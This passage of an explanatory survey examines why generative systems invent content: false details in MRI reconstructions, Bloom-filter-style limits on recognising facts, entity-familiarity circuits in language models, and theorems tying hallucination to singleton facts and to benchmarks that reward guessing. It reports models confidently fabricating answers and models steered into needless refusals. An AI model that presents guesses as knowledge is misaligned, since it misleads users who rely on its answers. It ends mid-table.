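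Their standard of realism is stricter than Blau and Michaeli's because it requires the outputs for each damaged picture to have the same distribution as the originals that could have produced it. If a program meets this standard perfectly, its output and the original are independent draws from the same distribution. By a standard inequality, the entropy power of their difference is at least the sum of their separate entropy powers. Each of those equals the inherent uncertainty, so the uncertainty of the error is at least twice the inherent uncertainty. For bell-curve data, it is exactly twice. As the required realism falls, the lower bound drops smoothly from twice the inherent uncertainty to the inherent uncertainty itself.

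Entropy power is narrower than the word "uncertainty" suggests, because it measures only errors that change with the program's random seed. A program that always gives the same output for the same input has the lowest possible score, even if that output contains an invented tumour, because subtracting a fixed picture doesn't make the original any harder to predict. The doubling comes from randomness that the decoder adds. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* distinguishes false outputs that change with the seed from those that recur every time, and reports a narrower use of "confabulation" for the changeable ones.

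Cohen and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks. In super-resolution, programs enlarged photographs that had been shrunk to a quarter of their width and height. The programs ranged from older networks built for accuracy to diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. In inpainting, diffusion models filled in missing regions. The researchers used automatic scoring programs to rate how good the results looked.

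No program combined low uncertainty with high visual quality. Among the super-resolution programs closest to the limit, uncertainty rose sharply for modest gains in quality. Higher uncertainty also went with higher distortion in both tasks. But the entropy of whole images is very hard to estimate, so the main results use an upper bound calculated from how errors vary together across the image. Cohen and colleagues show examples where better-looking results contain more invented content, but they did not count false details.

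### Invented detail in medical scans

MRI scans are slow, so hospitals increasingly take fewer measurements and use a neural network to reconstruct the image. The scanner then acts as a lossy encoder and the network as the decoder.

Suppose two brains differ only by a small spot that barely affects the measurements. A network that reliably shows the spot when it is there will tend to show it when it isn't, because the measurements are almost the same in both cases. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove that a network can add a false detail in this way only if the detail barely affects the measurements. They also prove a limit on the size of such a detail when the network's outputs are realistic and fit the measurements, and researchers can estimate this limit without knowing the true picture. However, they show that some small false details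 are inevitable if the output hardly changes when the noise does, or if the network fits the measurements and limits its output to a narrow enough range of pictures.

Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of one commercial system for accelerated brain MRI. In 95.7 per cent of the accelerated sequences, image quality was at least as good as in standard scans, but 84.8 per cent had new artifacts and 27.3 per cent had existing artifacts that became more pronounced. Artifacts include much more than invented anatomy, so these figures are not rates of confabulation. In two patients, however, the accelerated images looked slightly better than the standard ones but also showed spots in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. Other scans from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions there.

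Doctors can often recognise traditional artifacts in medical images, such as streaks or the effects of a patient moving, as faults, according to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026). A false structure that looks like anatomy has no such visible sign of being a fault. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) lists one possible cause of these false structures as training that pushes outputs to match the distribution of real images, which is what Blau and Michaeli's theory would predict.

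The danger also depends on how much information is missing. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) warns that false lesions may appear or real ones disappear at very high acceleration. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* reports that the risk rises as the scanner samples less data.

A sharper reconstruction does not always lead doctors to see more false lesions. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, three readers looked for tumours in brain scans reconstructed with and without super-resolution. All three marked fewer false tumours with it (72 against 95, 133 against 166, and 39 against 71), although only the third reader's improvement was statistically significant. Their ability to find real tumours did not change significantly.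 Both versions used deep learning, so the comparison doesn't show how either would do against a conventional scan, but it does show that what a decoder learned in training can remove misleading noise as well as add misleading detail.

### Does invention grow with the decoder's freedom?

The theory in *Do You Remember?* gives the decoder's role a formula:

hallucination ∝ F × (1 − C)

F, the decoder's freedom, is the number of valid outputs consistent with the stored version. The paper calls C the compression loss, but defines it as the mutual information between the input and the stored version and treats compression with a high C as nearly lossless. The loss is therefore 1 − C. This requires C to be a fraction of the total, since mutual information can be much larger than one bit, but the definition omits this.

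In the example of +1 and −1, the formula does not distinguish a decoder that outputs 0 from one that picks +1 or −1 at random. Two values are consistent with an empty memory, so F is 2 for both decoders, though only the random one produces realistic false values. A deterministic decoder that always outputs +1 is wrong as often as the random one, although the paper describes deterministic decoders as having low freedom and therefore few hallucinations. F and C are also not independent. The less detail a stored version keeps, the more outputs are consistent with it, so multiplying F by the loss partly counts the same thing twice.

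The paper presents the formula as a hypothesis that its experiments do not test. The experiments compressed about 99,000 face photographs into a shared memory and measured how closely a decoder's pictures resembled ten new photographs. When the memory grew from 64 slots to 1,024, a standard score of visual difference fell from 0.123 to 0.056. This fits the idea that storing more reduces error, but the score does not count invented features, and the experiments did not vary the decoder's freedom separately.

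Another result from the paper bears more directly on step 4. At first, a decoder produced blurred facial outlines from the internal states of a language model that had processed pictures of faces, which suggested that the gist of each face had survived. In a later controlled comparison, a decoder of the same design produced clear faces from the compressed image codes but only noise from the language model's states. The paper concludes that the earlier outlines probably came from the decoder's own bias toward face-like images. If so, the decoder had produced something like a face with almost no information about the original.

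### From pictures to sentences

A blurred pixel shows that detail has been lost, but text has no equivalent. If the compressed data does not determine whether a room measures 14.13 or 21.11 square metres, a decoder could output the average, but 17.62 looks just as definite as either number, and two surnames have no average.

Blau and Michaeli's basic theorem still applies, because it holds for any measure of distortion, including the share of wrong answers. But the penalty for realism is different under this measure. Suppose that, given what a system has stored, one name has a 60 per cent chance of being right and another has a 40 per cent chance. Always giving the likelier name is wrong 40 per cent of the time, while sampling, which gives each name with the same probability that it is right, is wrong 48 per cent of the time. A short calculation shows that sampling never more than doubles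 the error rate. If all the answers are equally likely, as with a random door code the system has not stored, sampling is no worse than the best guess.

But both decoders name somebody. So a text decoder will confabulate even without a demand for realism if it must give a specific answer and doesn't warn that it is guessing. Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't transfer directly to text, because entropy power requires continuous values. For choices such as +1 or −1, or one word or another, entropy power is zero with or without realism.

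Language models are trained to produce realistic text, though. The first stage of training adjusts a model until its next-word probabilities match its training text as closely as possible, and chatbots usually sample from such probabilities. A model can still learn to hedge this way, because real text includes phrases like "about 20" and "I don't know". But people hedge when they lack a detail, so a model that only imitated them would hedge in the same places, even if its own memory has gaps elsewhere.

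Fluency is a poor guide to those gaps. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary models with models trained under differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single training example. The private models often wrote text with lower perplexity, meaning it was more predictable and, by this measure, more fluent. But the ordinary models scored higher on factual accuracy. Across individual texts, perplexity did not predict accuracy.

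The closest equivalent of blur in text is a less specific statement. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes selective abstraction, a method that scores a model's confidence in each part of its answer and rewrites the doubtful parts in more general terms. Raising the confidence threshold removes more detail and makes the answer more reliable. Removing enough detail leaves nothing useful. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives the example of a model that never hallucinates because its only output is "I am a language model".

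Vague text has an advantage over a blurred image because it can still be true. The blurred answer 0 is strictly false, since the value is always +1 or −1, but a range of floor areas can be true, as with the ten-bit memory for room labels. However, a system can be vague in the right places only if its confidence scores are lower for the details it lacks.

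## What it costs a system to know what it does not know

To say "I don't know" in the right places, a system has to distinguish the facts it has stored from everything else, and this takes memory. The calculation in which 640 bits gave 192 correct door codes and no wrong ones did not include that memory, because it relied on a staff list in a known order.

If there is no such list and people can ask about any name, the system has to recognise the names whose codes it holds. If it is allowed to wrongly accept one in a hundred other names, this takes at least 6.6 bits per name for a set of names chosen in advance. Each code takes another 3.3 bits, so 640 bits now cover only 64 employees. When the system wrongly accepts a name, it gives out a code for someone who has none.

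### Bloom filters

The best-known data structure for this kind of test is the Bloom filter, which Burton Howard Bloom proposed in 1970. It checks whether an item belongs to a set without storing the items themselves.

The filter starts as a row of bits, all 0. It uses a few hash functions, which are fixed rules that each turn any piece of text into a position in the row. The positions look random, but the same text always gives the same ones. To add a name, the filter sets the bits at that name's positions to 1. To check a name, it looks at the bits in that name's positions. If any bit is 0, the name was never added. If they are all 1, the filter accepts the name.

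Suppose a filter has a row of 12 bits, all starting at 0, and two hash functions that give each name two positions. Adding Adams sets bits 3 and 8 to 1, and adding Baker sets bits 5 and 11. Clark's positions are 2 and 8. Bit 2 is still 0, so the filter correctly rejects Clark. Davis's positions are 3 and 11, which Adams and Baker have already set to 1, so the filter accepts Davis, who was never added. This is a false acceptance. The filter never rejects a name that was added, because a bit set to 1 is never changed back to 0.

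With m bits, n names and k hash functions, the chance of accepting a name that is not in the set is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

where e^(−kn/m) is the share of bits that are still 0. With the best choice of k, a false acceptance rate of 1 per cent takes about 9.6 bits per name. The theoretical minimum is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, which cleverer filters can approach. Neither figure depends on how long the names are or how many other names exist.

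Bloom's example was a program that hyphenates words. Nine-tenths of the words in its dictionary followed simple rules, and the program had to look up the rest on a slow disk. It could use a filter to identify which words to look up. A false acceptance wasted a little time but did no other harm, because the disk held the right answer. A system with only the filter has no stored answers to check against.

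### Facts as a set to recognise

Guo and Li apply the same idea to language models. They imagine a closed world with a fixed, finite set of u plausible claims, of which a fixed set of n are facts that the model has learned. Every other claim counts as a non-fact. The facts are selected at random, so no rule picks them out. The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the claim is one of the facts.

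Let μK be the distribution of scores that facts receive and μN the distribution of scores that non-facts receive. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are, in bits:

KL(μK‖μN) = Σ μK(x) · log₂(μK(x) / μN(x))

The sum runs over the possible scores x. It is zero if facts and non-facts get the same scores equally often, and infinite if facts get some score that non-facts never get. Guo and Li proved that, when facts are a tiny fraction of all claims, the minimum number of bits per fact needed to keep errors within chosen limits equals the smallest KL divergence of any pair of score distributions that meets those limits.

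To see why, suppose the system accepts every fact and a fraction q of the non-facts. For any memory setting, it accepts about q × u claims, which must include all n facts. The probability that a given setting accepts every claim in a random set of n is about qⁿ. The memory therefore needs at least 1/qⁿ settings to cover every possible set of facts, which is log₂(1/q) bits per fact. The KL formula gives the same number.

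For scores in general, the encoder and decoder can share random tables, like the random lists for the door codes, in which every claim has a score drawn from μN. In nearly all of these tables, the facts score like everything else, but in a few the facts' scores follow μK. The chance of this is about 2 to the power −n × KL, so the encoder has to search about 2 to the power n × KL tables to find one, and storing that table's number takes n × KL bits. The divergence is thus the number of bits per fact used to distinguish the facts' scores from those of other claims, which take no extra bits to store.

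### Why some non-facts score as high as facts

How a system should use its scores depends on the penalty for a bad one. Guo and Li first use log-loss, the standard penalty for training a network to estimate probabilities. For a score of x, the penalty is −ln x if the item is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it is a non-fact. The penalty for a fact is therefore 0.11 at a score of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and infinite at 0.

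For any limited memory, they proved that there is exactly one best arrangement. All facts get the same score, x\*. Most non-facts may get 0, but a fraction q\* of them get exactly x\* as well, where

q\* = 2^(−bits per fact)

With 2 bits per fact, a quarter of the non-facts look just like facts. Guo and Li call this overlap the "hallucination channel".

If a non-fact has a middling score that no fact has, the system can lower that score to 0, which reduces the penalty and takes no extra memory. So any non-fact that scores above 0 must share its score with some facts. No fact can score 0, because the penalty would be infinite. A longer calculation shows that all facts share a single score. A cut-off therefore can't help, because any cut-off that lets a fact through also lets through every non-fact that scores above 0.

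The theorem allows x\*, the best shared score, to be low. At 2 bits per fact, x\* is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, if facts and non-facts carry equal weight in training. If non-facts carry a hundred times as much weight, it drops to about 0.04. In both cases a quarter of the non-facts are indistinguishable from facts, but in the second case the system does not seem at all certain about either group. The choice of weights therefore determines how confident the system seems about the non-facts that pass for facts, while memory determines how many there are.

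The score of 0.8 is also well calibrated on a test with equal numbers of facts and non-facts, because four-fifths of the claims that receive it are facts. A system can therefore be calibrated on one mix of questions and still confidently accept false claims, and its calibration does not carry over to a mix with more non-facts.

### The experiments

Guo and Li trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings, the "facts", from all other 15-letter strings. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, or roughly 0.6 to 2.2 per fact. In each of 30,000 rounds, each network trained on all the facts and an equal number of new non-facts.

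Most non-facts scored near 0, but a visible tail scored as high as the facts. The divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12 per cent above the minimum for the networks' losses and came to about 2 bits per parameter, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements. Giving facts more weight made the networks more confident about them and sharply increased false acceptance. The results fitted less well when facts had little weight, as the scores of both groups spread out instead of gathering at two points.

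The theorem assumes that facts are rare, so Guo and Li also tried smaller universes. With equal weights, the results were:

| Facts as a share of all claims | Measured bits per fact | Theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.81 | 1.61 |
| 3% | 1.95 | 1.74 |
| 30% | 3.86 | 2.75 |

The match is close until facts make up a large part of the universe.

Guo and Li then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an existing language model with two billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 numbers of 13 digits, training only a small LoRA adapter. In one version the numbers were drawn at random from 10¹³ possibilities. In the other they were real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, and the non-facts were imitations with genuine opening digits and a valid final check digit. Over twelve runs, the divergence was 14 to 22 per cent above the minimum. The model learned much faster than a network trained from scratch,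 but its earlier training did not noticeably improve the trade-off.

One ISBN run stored 3.44 bits per fact. Even a perfectly efficient system with that much memory would accept about 9 per cent of the imitations, since 2^(−3.44) is 0.09.

These experiments are better evidence for the predicted shape of the errors than for a shortage of memory as their cause. Guo and Li calculated both the divergence and its minimum from the networks' scores and did not measure memory separately. The larger adapters stored only about 0.17 bits per parameter. At 0.53, the lowest rate that Tan and colleagues found for similar adapters, they could have stored about three times as much. The theorem applies to whatever information a system has stored, so it holds whether the limit comes from the adapter's size or from its training. But if training is the limit, better training might reduce the errors without a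 larger adapter.

### Forgetting as the alternative

A system that simply accepts or rejects each claim has another option, which is to forget some of the facts. If it rejects a fraction f of the facts and accepts a fraction a of the non-facts, Guo and Li's theorem gives the minimum memory as

bits per fact = (1 − f) log₂((1 − f)/a) + f log₂(f/(1 − a))

The table below is a calculation from this formula for a memory of 2 bits per fact.

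| Facts forgotten | Non-facts accepted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 25% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 75% | 0.04% |

Forgetting half the facts cuts false acceptance by a factor of about sixteen. A system that drops half the facts can use 4 bits for each of the others, which alone would reduce false acceptance to 2⁻⁴, or 6.3 per cent. The rest of the gain comes from letting the encoder choose which half to drop. There are nearly 2ⁿ ways to pick half of n facts, so it is much easier to find a memory setting that accepts some half than one that accepts a particular half. This has the same effect as adding 2 more bits per remaining fact.

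A language model probably cannot use much of that freedom, because what it forgets depends largely on how often each fact appeared in training. The 6.3 per cent figure is the better guide for a model that keeps common facts and loses rare ones.

The table also qualifies the paper's main claim, that the best strategy with limited memory is to accept some non-facts rather than forget facts or abstain. That is true under log-loss, where the penalty for complete forgetting is infinite. But suppose the penalty is the same for each percentage point of facts forgotten or non-facts accepted. Forgetting 5 per cent of the facts then lowers false acceptance from 25 to 19 per cent, so the total penalty falls from 25 to 24. The gain is small, but the formula implies that with fixed penalties it is always better to forget at least a little, and to forget more as the penalty for false acceptance rises.

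Guo and Li point out that any procedure that ends in accepting or rejecting a claim, however many checks it includes, is a filter of this kind. Without extra memory, a more cautious cut-off reduces false acceptances only by rejecting more facts. Guo and Li see this as an explanation for chatbots that both invent answers and refuse questions they could have answered.

### The price of never being fooled

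If a is zero, the formula gives an infinite number of bits of memory for any system that accepts any facts at all. Guo and Li conclude that there is no "reverse Bloom filter", one that may forget facts but never accepts a non-fact.

This holds in the limit where the universe of claims grows without end. For a universe of fixed size u, a system needs only a finite amount of memory to store n facts and never accept a false one. There are C(u, n) possible sets of n facts, so an exact list takes log₂ C(u, n) bits. For 10,000 facts among 10¹³ strings, that is about 31 bits per fact, nearly five times the 6.6 bits needed by the best filter that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of false claims.

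The 31 bits at zero are what it takes to store each fact in full. Writing out a 13-digit number takes 43 bits, but a list needs about 12 fewer bits per number because the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

A system with only 6.6 bits per fact could also reach zero false positives by listing about a fifth of the facts exactly and rejecting everything else. A reverse Bloom filter is therefore possible in a finite universe, but at this size it loses about four-fifths of the facts. Kalai and colleagues note that a database works this way if it answers the questions on its list and replies "I don't know" to all others.

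The memory needed depends heavily on how many claims are plausible. Each tenfold increase in that number adds 3.3 bits per fact to an exact list. For 10,000 facts among Guo and Li's 15-letter strings, the list would take roughly 59 bits per fact. If only a million claims were plausible, it would take 8.1 bits per fact, hardly more than the filter. In a narrow field, such as the stations on a railway network, a system can feasibly store an exact list and detect any claim that isn't on it. A general chatbot has to deal with any name or title a user might type, including invented ones, and that set has no clear boundary.

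### What the theorem assumes

Real facts are seldom a random selection from the plausible claims. Someone who has never heard of a particular French village can still guess that its name is more likely to be French than Finnish, and such regularities make facts easier to recognise. The ISBN experiment allowed for this to some extent, since its non-facts copied the visible structure of real ISBNs. That left the part of each number that no rule predicts. The experiment shows that the theorem applies to that part, but not how much of ordinary knowledge is similarly unpredictable.

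The theorem also counts every non-fact equally, but users do not pick their questions at random from the universe of claims. Consider a system that accepts every fact and 1 per cent of non-facts. If one question in ten concerns a non-fact, only about 0.1 per cent of the claims it accepts are false. If 99 questions in 100 concern non-facts, about half of the claims it accepts are false. A system that seems reliable to someone asking about well-known people can therefore seem much less so to someone who keeps testing it with made-up names.

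In Guo and Li's closed world, a true claim that the model never learned counts as a non-fact. An ISBN in the experiment was "false" if it was not among the 10,000, even if it belonged to a real book. The closed world thus merges information about what is true with information about which examples happened to be in the training data. Xu and colleagues, who describe Guo and Li's analysis as the closest to their own work on random facts, keep the two separate in their framework.

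The training in these experiments also differed from a chatbot's. Guo and Li's networks were trained on thousands of labelled non-facts in every round and had to produce a single score. The text used to train a language model to predict the next word contains almost no sentences marked as false. Guo and Li cite an earlier experiment with 400,000 invented profiles as evidence that their theory applies more widely. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost everything wrong about people who appeared only four times, and the largest, with about 253 million, was right about 40 per cent of the time. When the models failed, they wrote grammatical but false profiles. That fits the theory, but a model trained only to complete profiles would be expected to do the same, however much memory it had.

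The membership test also leaves out the content of the answer. In *The Cost of Compression*, too few bits lead to wrong digits, but in Guo and Li's test they lead the system to accept claims it should reject. A chatbot asked for a stranger's birthday could make both mistakes, first treating the person as familiar and then giving a wrong date.

### How language models recognise names

Language models have something like a test for familiar names. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced one in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of features (directions in the model's internal activity) that push it towards replying that it can't answer. These features are active by default when a user asks a question, but other features switch them off when the model recognises a name.

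The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the question was about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin. Without the chat format, it answered "pickleball" even with no intervention, so the default refusal seems to come from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers warned that they had found only part of the mechanism. The interventions had to be very strong, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

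Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between. In the models' internal activity, they found some directions that were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown names, across all four types. For example, the film title "12 Angry Men" activated a "known" direction, and "20 Angry Men" activated an "unknown" one.

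These directions affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" direction in the smallest Gemma model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing it made refusals much rarer. When they strengthened the "known" direction, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The directions came from the model before chat training, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing signal.

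A model can be familiar with an entity and still be wrong about it. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, reports that the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic, and that steering its entity recognition still works on this false belief.

A model's familiarity with a name can also be a matter of degree. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish people and places, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. In every family of models, a simple classifier could separate real names from invented ones using the model's internal state just before it began to answer. The signal also rose with a name's popularity in models with extra training on Polish, but it hardly did in the others.

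Only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, refused questions spontaneously. On an earlier set of names, it refused 24 per cent of questions about well-known names and 73 per cent of questions about unknown ones. Brzezinka could raise the refusal rate for well-known names to 100 per cent, or lower the rate for unknown names to zero, by shifting the model's activity along a single familiarity direction.

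### Whether a misfire is a false acceptance

A familiarity signal that is too strong has the same effect as a filter's false acceptance, because the model answers when it doesn't know the answer. The steering experiments also seem to move the model along Guo and Li's trade-off, since weakening the signal makes it refuse to answer questions about names it knows, and strengthening the signal makes it invent details about names it doesn't.

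But in the clearest misfire that Anthropic traced, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave the title of a famous one that he did not write. Asked the same about a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name had partly activated the "known answer" features, and when Anthropic suppressed these strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by him too. The model had correctly recognized the name but treated that recognition as a sign that it could recall a particular fact about the person.

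One could still describe this as a crude filter that stores names and accepts any claim about a stored name. Such a filter would save a lot of memory. At 6.6 bits per item, it would need 6.6 bits to recognise a person, instead of 132 to recognise twenty facts about them one by one. But the Anthropic study did not examine whether a shortage of memory led the model to work this way. The model may just have learned that people usually ask about famous people's best-known facts, which it tends to know.

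The errors are also distributed differently. A Bloom filter accepts Davis by chance, and a name that resembles Adams is no more likely to be accepted than any other. A language model's familiarity depends on spelling, common first names and, in some models, fame, so we would expect its false acceptances to cluster around things it knows. Guo and Li's theorem limits only how many non-facts are accepted, so it is compatible with either pattern.

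A better test would teach models of the same size more and more names and check whether they accept more invented ones. The theorem predicts that they will once memory runs short. The studies of familiarity examined existing models without varying the number of names, so they show that the two mechanisms do a similar job, but not that they fail for the same reason.

Some parts of language models literally behave like Bloom filters. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) found that some attention heads, the units that make up attention layers, detect whether a word has appeared earlier in the same text. The errors of one head in the small model GPT-2 followed the Bloom filter formula almost perfectly. That head had a capacity of about 5 bits and was full after about 20 different words. Two other heads had false acceptance rates of at most 4 per cent, even after 180 words. But these heads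 track words in the current text, not facts the model learned in training.

Other evidence suggests that models often have the information they need to abstain but fail to act on it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each answer began, they measured the margin by which the model's strongest tendency to answer exceeded its strongest tendency to abstain. When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the margin was higher for the answerable question in about 81 per cent of pairs. Yet the margin favoured answering for an average of 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent in the best model to 41 per cent in the worst.

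Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5 per cent. Components that favour answering act early, and those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. When the model combined their contributions, it lost some of the information about whether a question was answerable. A small program that read the components directly made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often and cut needless refusals by a factor of 2.5. This improvement would not have been possible if the system had already been making the best use of its memory. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call the problem a failure of control rather than knowledge. *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post on a Llama model, likewise reports that the signal for whether a question has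 an answer is separate from the tendency to abstain.

Most of Nguyen and colleagues' questions were unanswerable for reasons unrelated to forgotten facts. Some had no definite answer, and others came with a text that did not contain the answer. Their results therefore cannot rule out that a model might have too little memory to recognise millions of names. Brzezinka's results are closer to that case. Qwen3-14B's internal state distinguished real Polish names from invented ones, but the model did not refuse to answer. It answered every question about obscure names with confident confabulations, and even for the most famous tenth of the names, only 16 per cent of its answers were correct. For the invented names, at least, it already had a signal that could have triggered an "I don't know", and more memory would not have made it use it.

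## Causes of invented answers other than compression

Several theorems imply that a language model might invent answers even if it had unlimited memory and stored its training text word for word, losing nothing to compression. The possible causes are gaps in the text, the way developers train and test models, and limits on what any program can compute.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves the best-known of these theorems, which concerns unstructured facts such as birthdays. A model whose output matches its training text closely enough must make false claims about such facts, at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the text.

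A text might contain a billion statements of people's birthdays. Einstein's comes up thousands of times, but 200 million of the statements concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in the text, perhaps because only an obituary gives them. To estimate how likely the next birthday statement from the same source is to concern somebody new, we can take a statement out of the text at random and treat it as the next one. It concerns somebody new exactly when the rest of the text doesn't give that person's birthday, which is true of 200 million statements in a billion, so the chance is about 20 per cent. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and which I. J. Good published in 1953. With a billion statements, it has at least a 99 per cent chance of being within 0.02 percentage points of the true figure.

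Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it writes with a given probability appear in real text with that probability, on average. About 20 per cent of further birthday statements would concern new people, so at least about 20 per cent of a calibrated model's birthday statements must also concern new people. But the model has no information about those birthdays, and only one date in 365 is right, so nearly all of these statements are false.

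The current form of the theorem also covers questions, and training text that sometimes includes "I don't know". It appears in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their 2025 paper. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered only once in the text, w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For the billion birthdays, s is 0.2 and w is 364, so a perfectly calibrated model is wrong at least 19 per cent of the time. The 2023 bound is no use for birthdays because, at the same level of confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, which comes to 0.82 here.

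The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model whose error rate in this example is at most 20 per cent, so the bound is nearly exact. The model memorises every answer in its training text, including the birthdays that appear there only once. For any other question, it abstains as often as real text would and otherwise picks an answer at random. All its errors therefore concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. The bound uses the birthdays that appear once only to estimate how often such people come up.

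Limited memory therefore plays no part in the theorem. Its assumptions are that the training text contains no errors, that it comes from an unchanging source, and that no pattern helps predict one fact from another. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and false statements in controlled experiments. According to Kalai and colleagues, the results largely agree with the theory.

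The weak point in using the theorem to argue that confabulation is unavoidable is its definition of "calibrated". The word usually describes a forecaster whose stated confidence matches how often the forecasts come true, but here it describes a model whose output matches the frequencies of a text. A model that answered "I don't know" about every stranger's birthday would be honest but miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because it would write that sentence far more often than people do. Matching frequencies is also not much of a virtue by itself. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that a model that gives every statement the same probability passes a calibration test that lumps all statements together.

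Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. After pretraining, developers train models further in ways that reduce both false statements and calibration. On a multiple-choice exam, for instance, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

The theorem also does not explain the invented references that made the problem notorious. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear several times, on web pages, in CVs and in indexes. Because few titles appear only once, there is little statistical pressure to make any up. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model's parameters have to encode much else besides titles. Compression may therefore contribute to the most familiar kind of confabulation, though nobody has shown that it does.

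### Writing and judging

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues derives the birthday result from a more general one, which compares writing valid statements with judging them. The test for judging consists half of valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half of errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it would write it with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Then

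rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in judging) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ again measures miscalibration.

The factor of two arises for both kinds of misjudgment. If the model accepts an error, it writes that error with a probability above 1/E. The error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of written errors as to its rate of misjudgments. If the model rejects some valid statements, their share of real text is twice their share of the test. A calibrated model must write rejected statements about as often as real text contains them. It writes each with a probability of at most 1/E, so the valid ones can fill at most V/E of its output, and errors must make up the rest of the rejected statements it writes.

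The first stage of training tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the accepted statements too much total probability, scaling down all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training tends to lower them.

The number of errors this forces depends on the subject. Correct spelling is easy to recognise, so a good model makes few spelling mistakes. A model can only guess whether a birthday missing from its training data is correct, so it misjudges half the time, and the formula implies that nearly all the birthdays of this kind that it writes are false.

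Other errors come from a model's design. Older "trigram" models predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone in both cases, so if the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. The lost information is part of the question, so more room for facts would not help. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Language models process text in fragments such as "EEP" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one D.

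None of this applies to a system that does not imitate its training text. For example, the database mentioned earlier answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, even with a calculator added. Because it is finite and lacks nearly everything there is to know, it is also a counterexample to the argument from compression. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. According to OpenAI's summary of their paper, accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions are unanswerable, but hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.

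### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess rather than abstain after later training because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero.

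They propose that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points, and that the instructions should state this. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for a model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer, and for one that picks a birthday at random.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above | 60 per cent sure | Random birthday |
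|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.99 |
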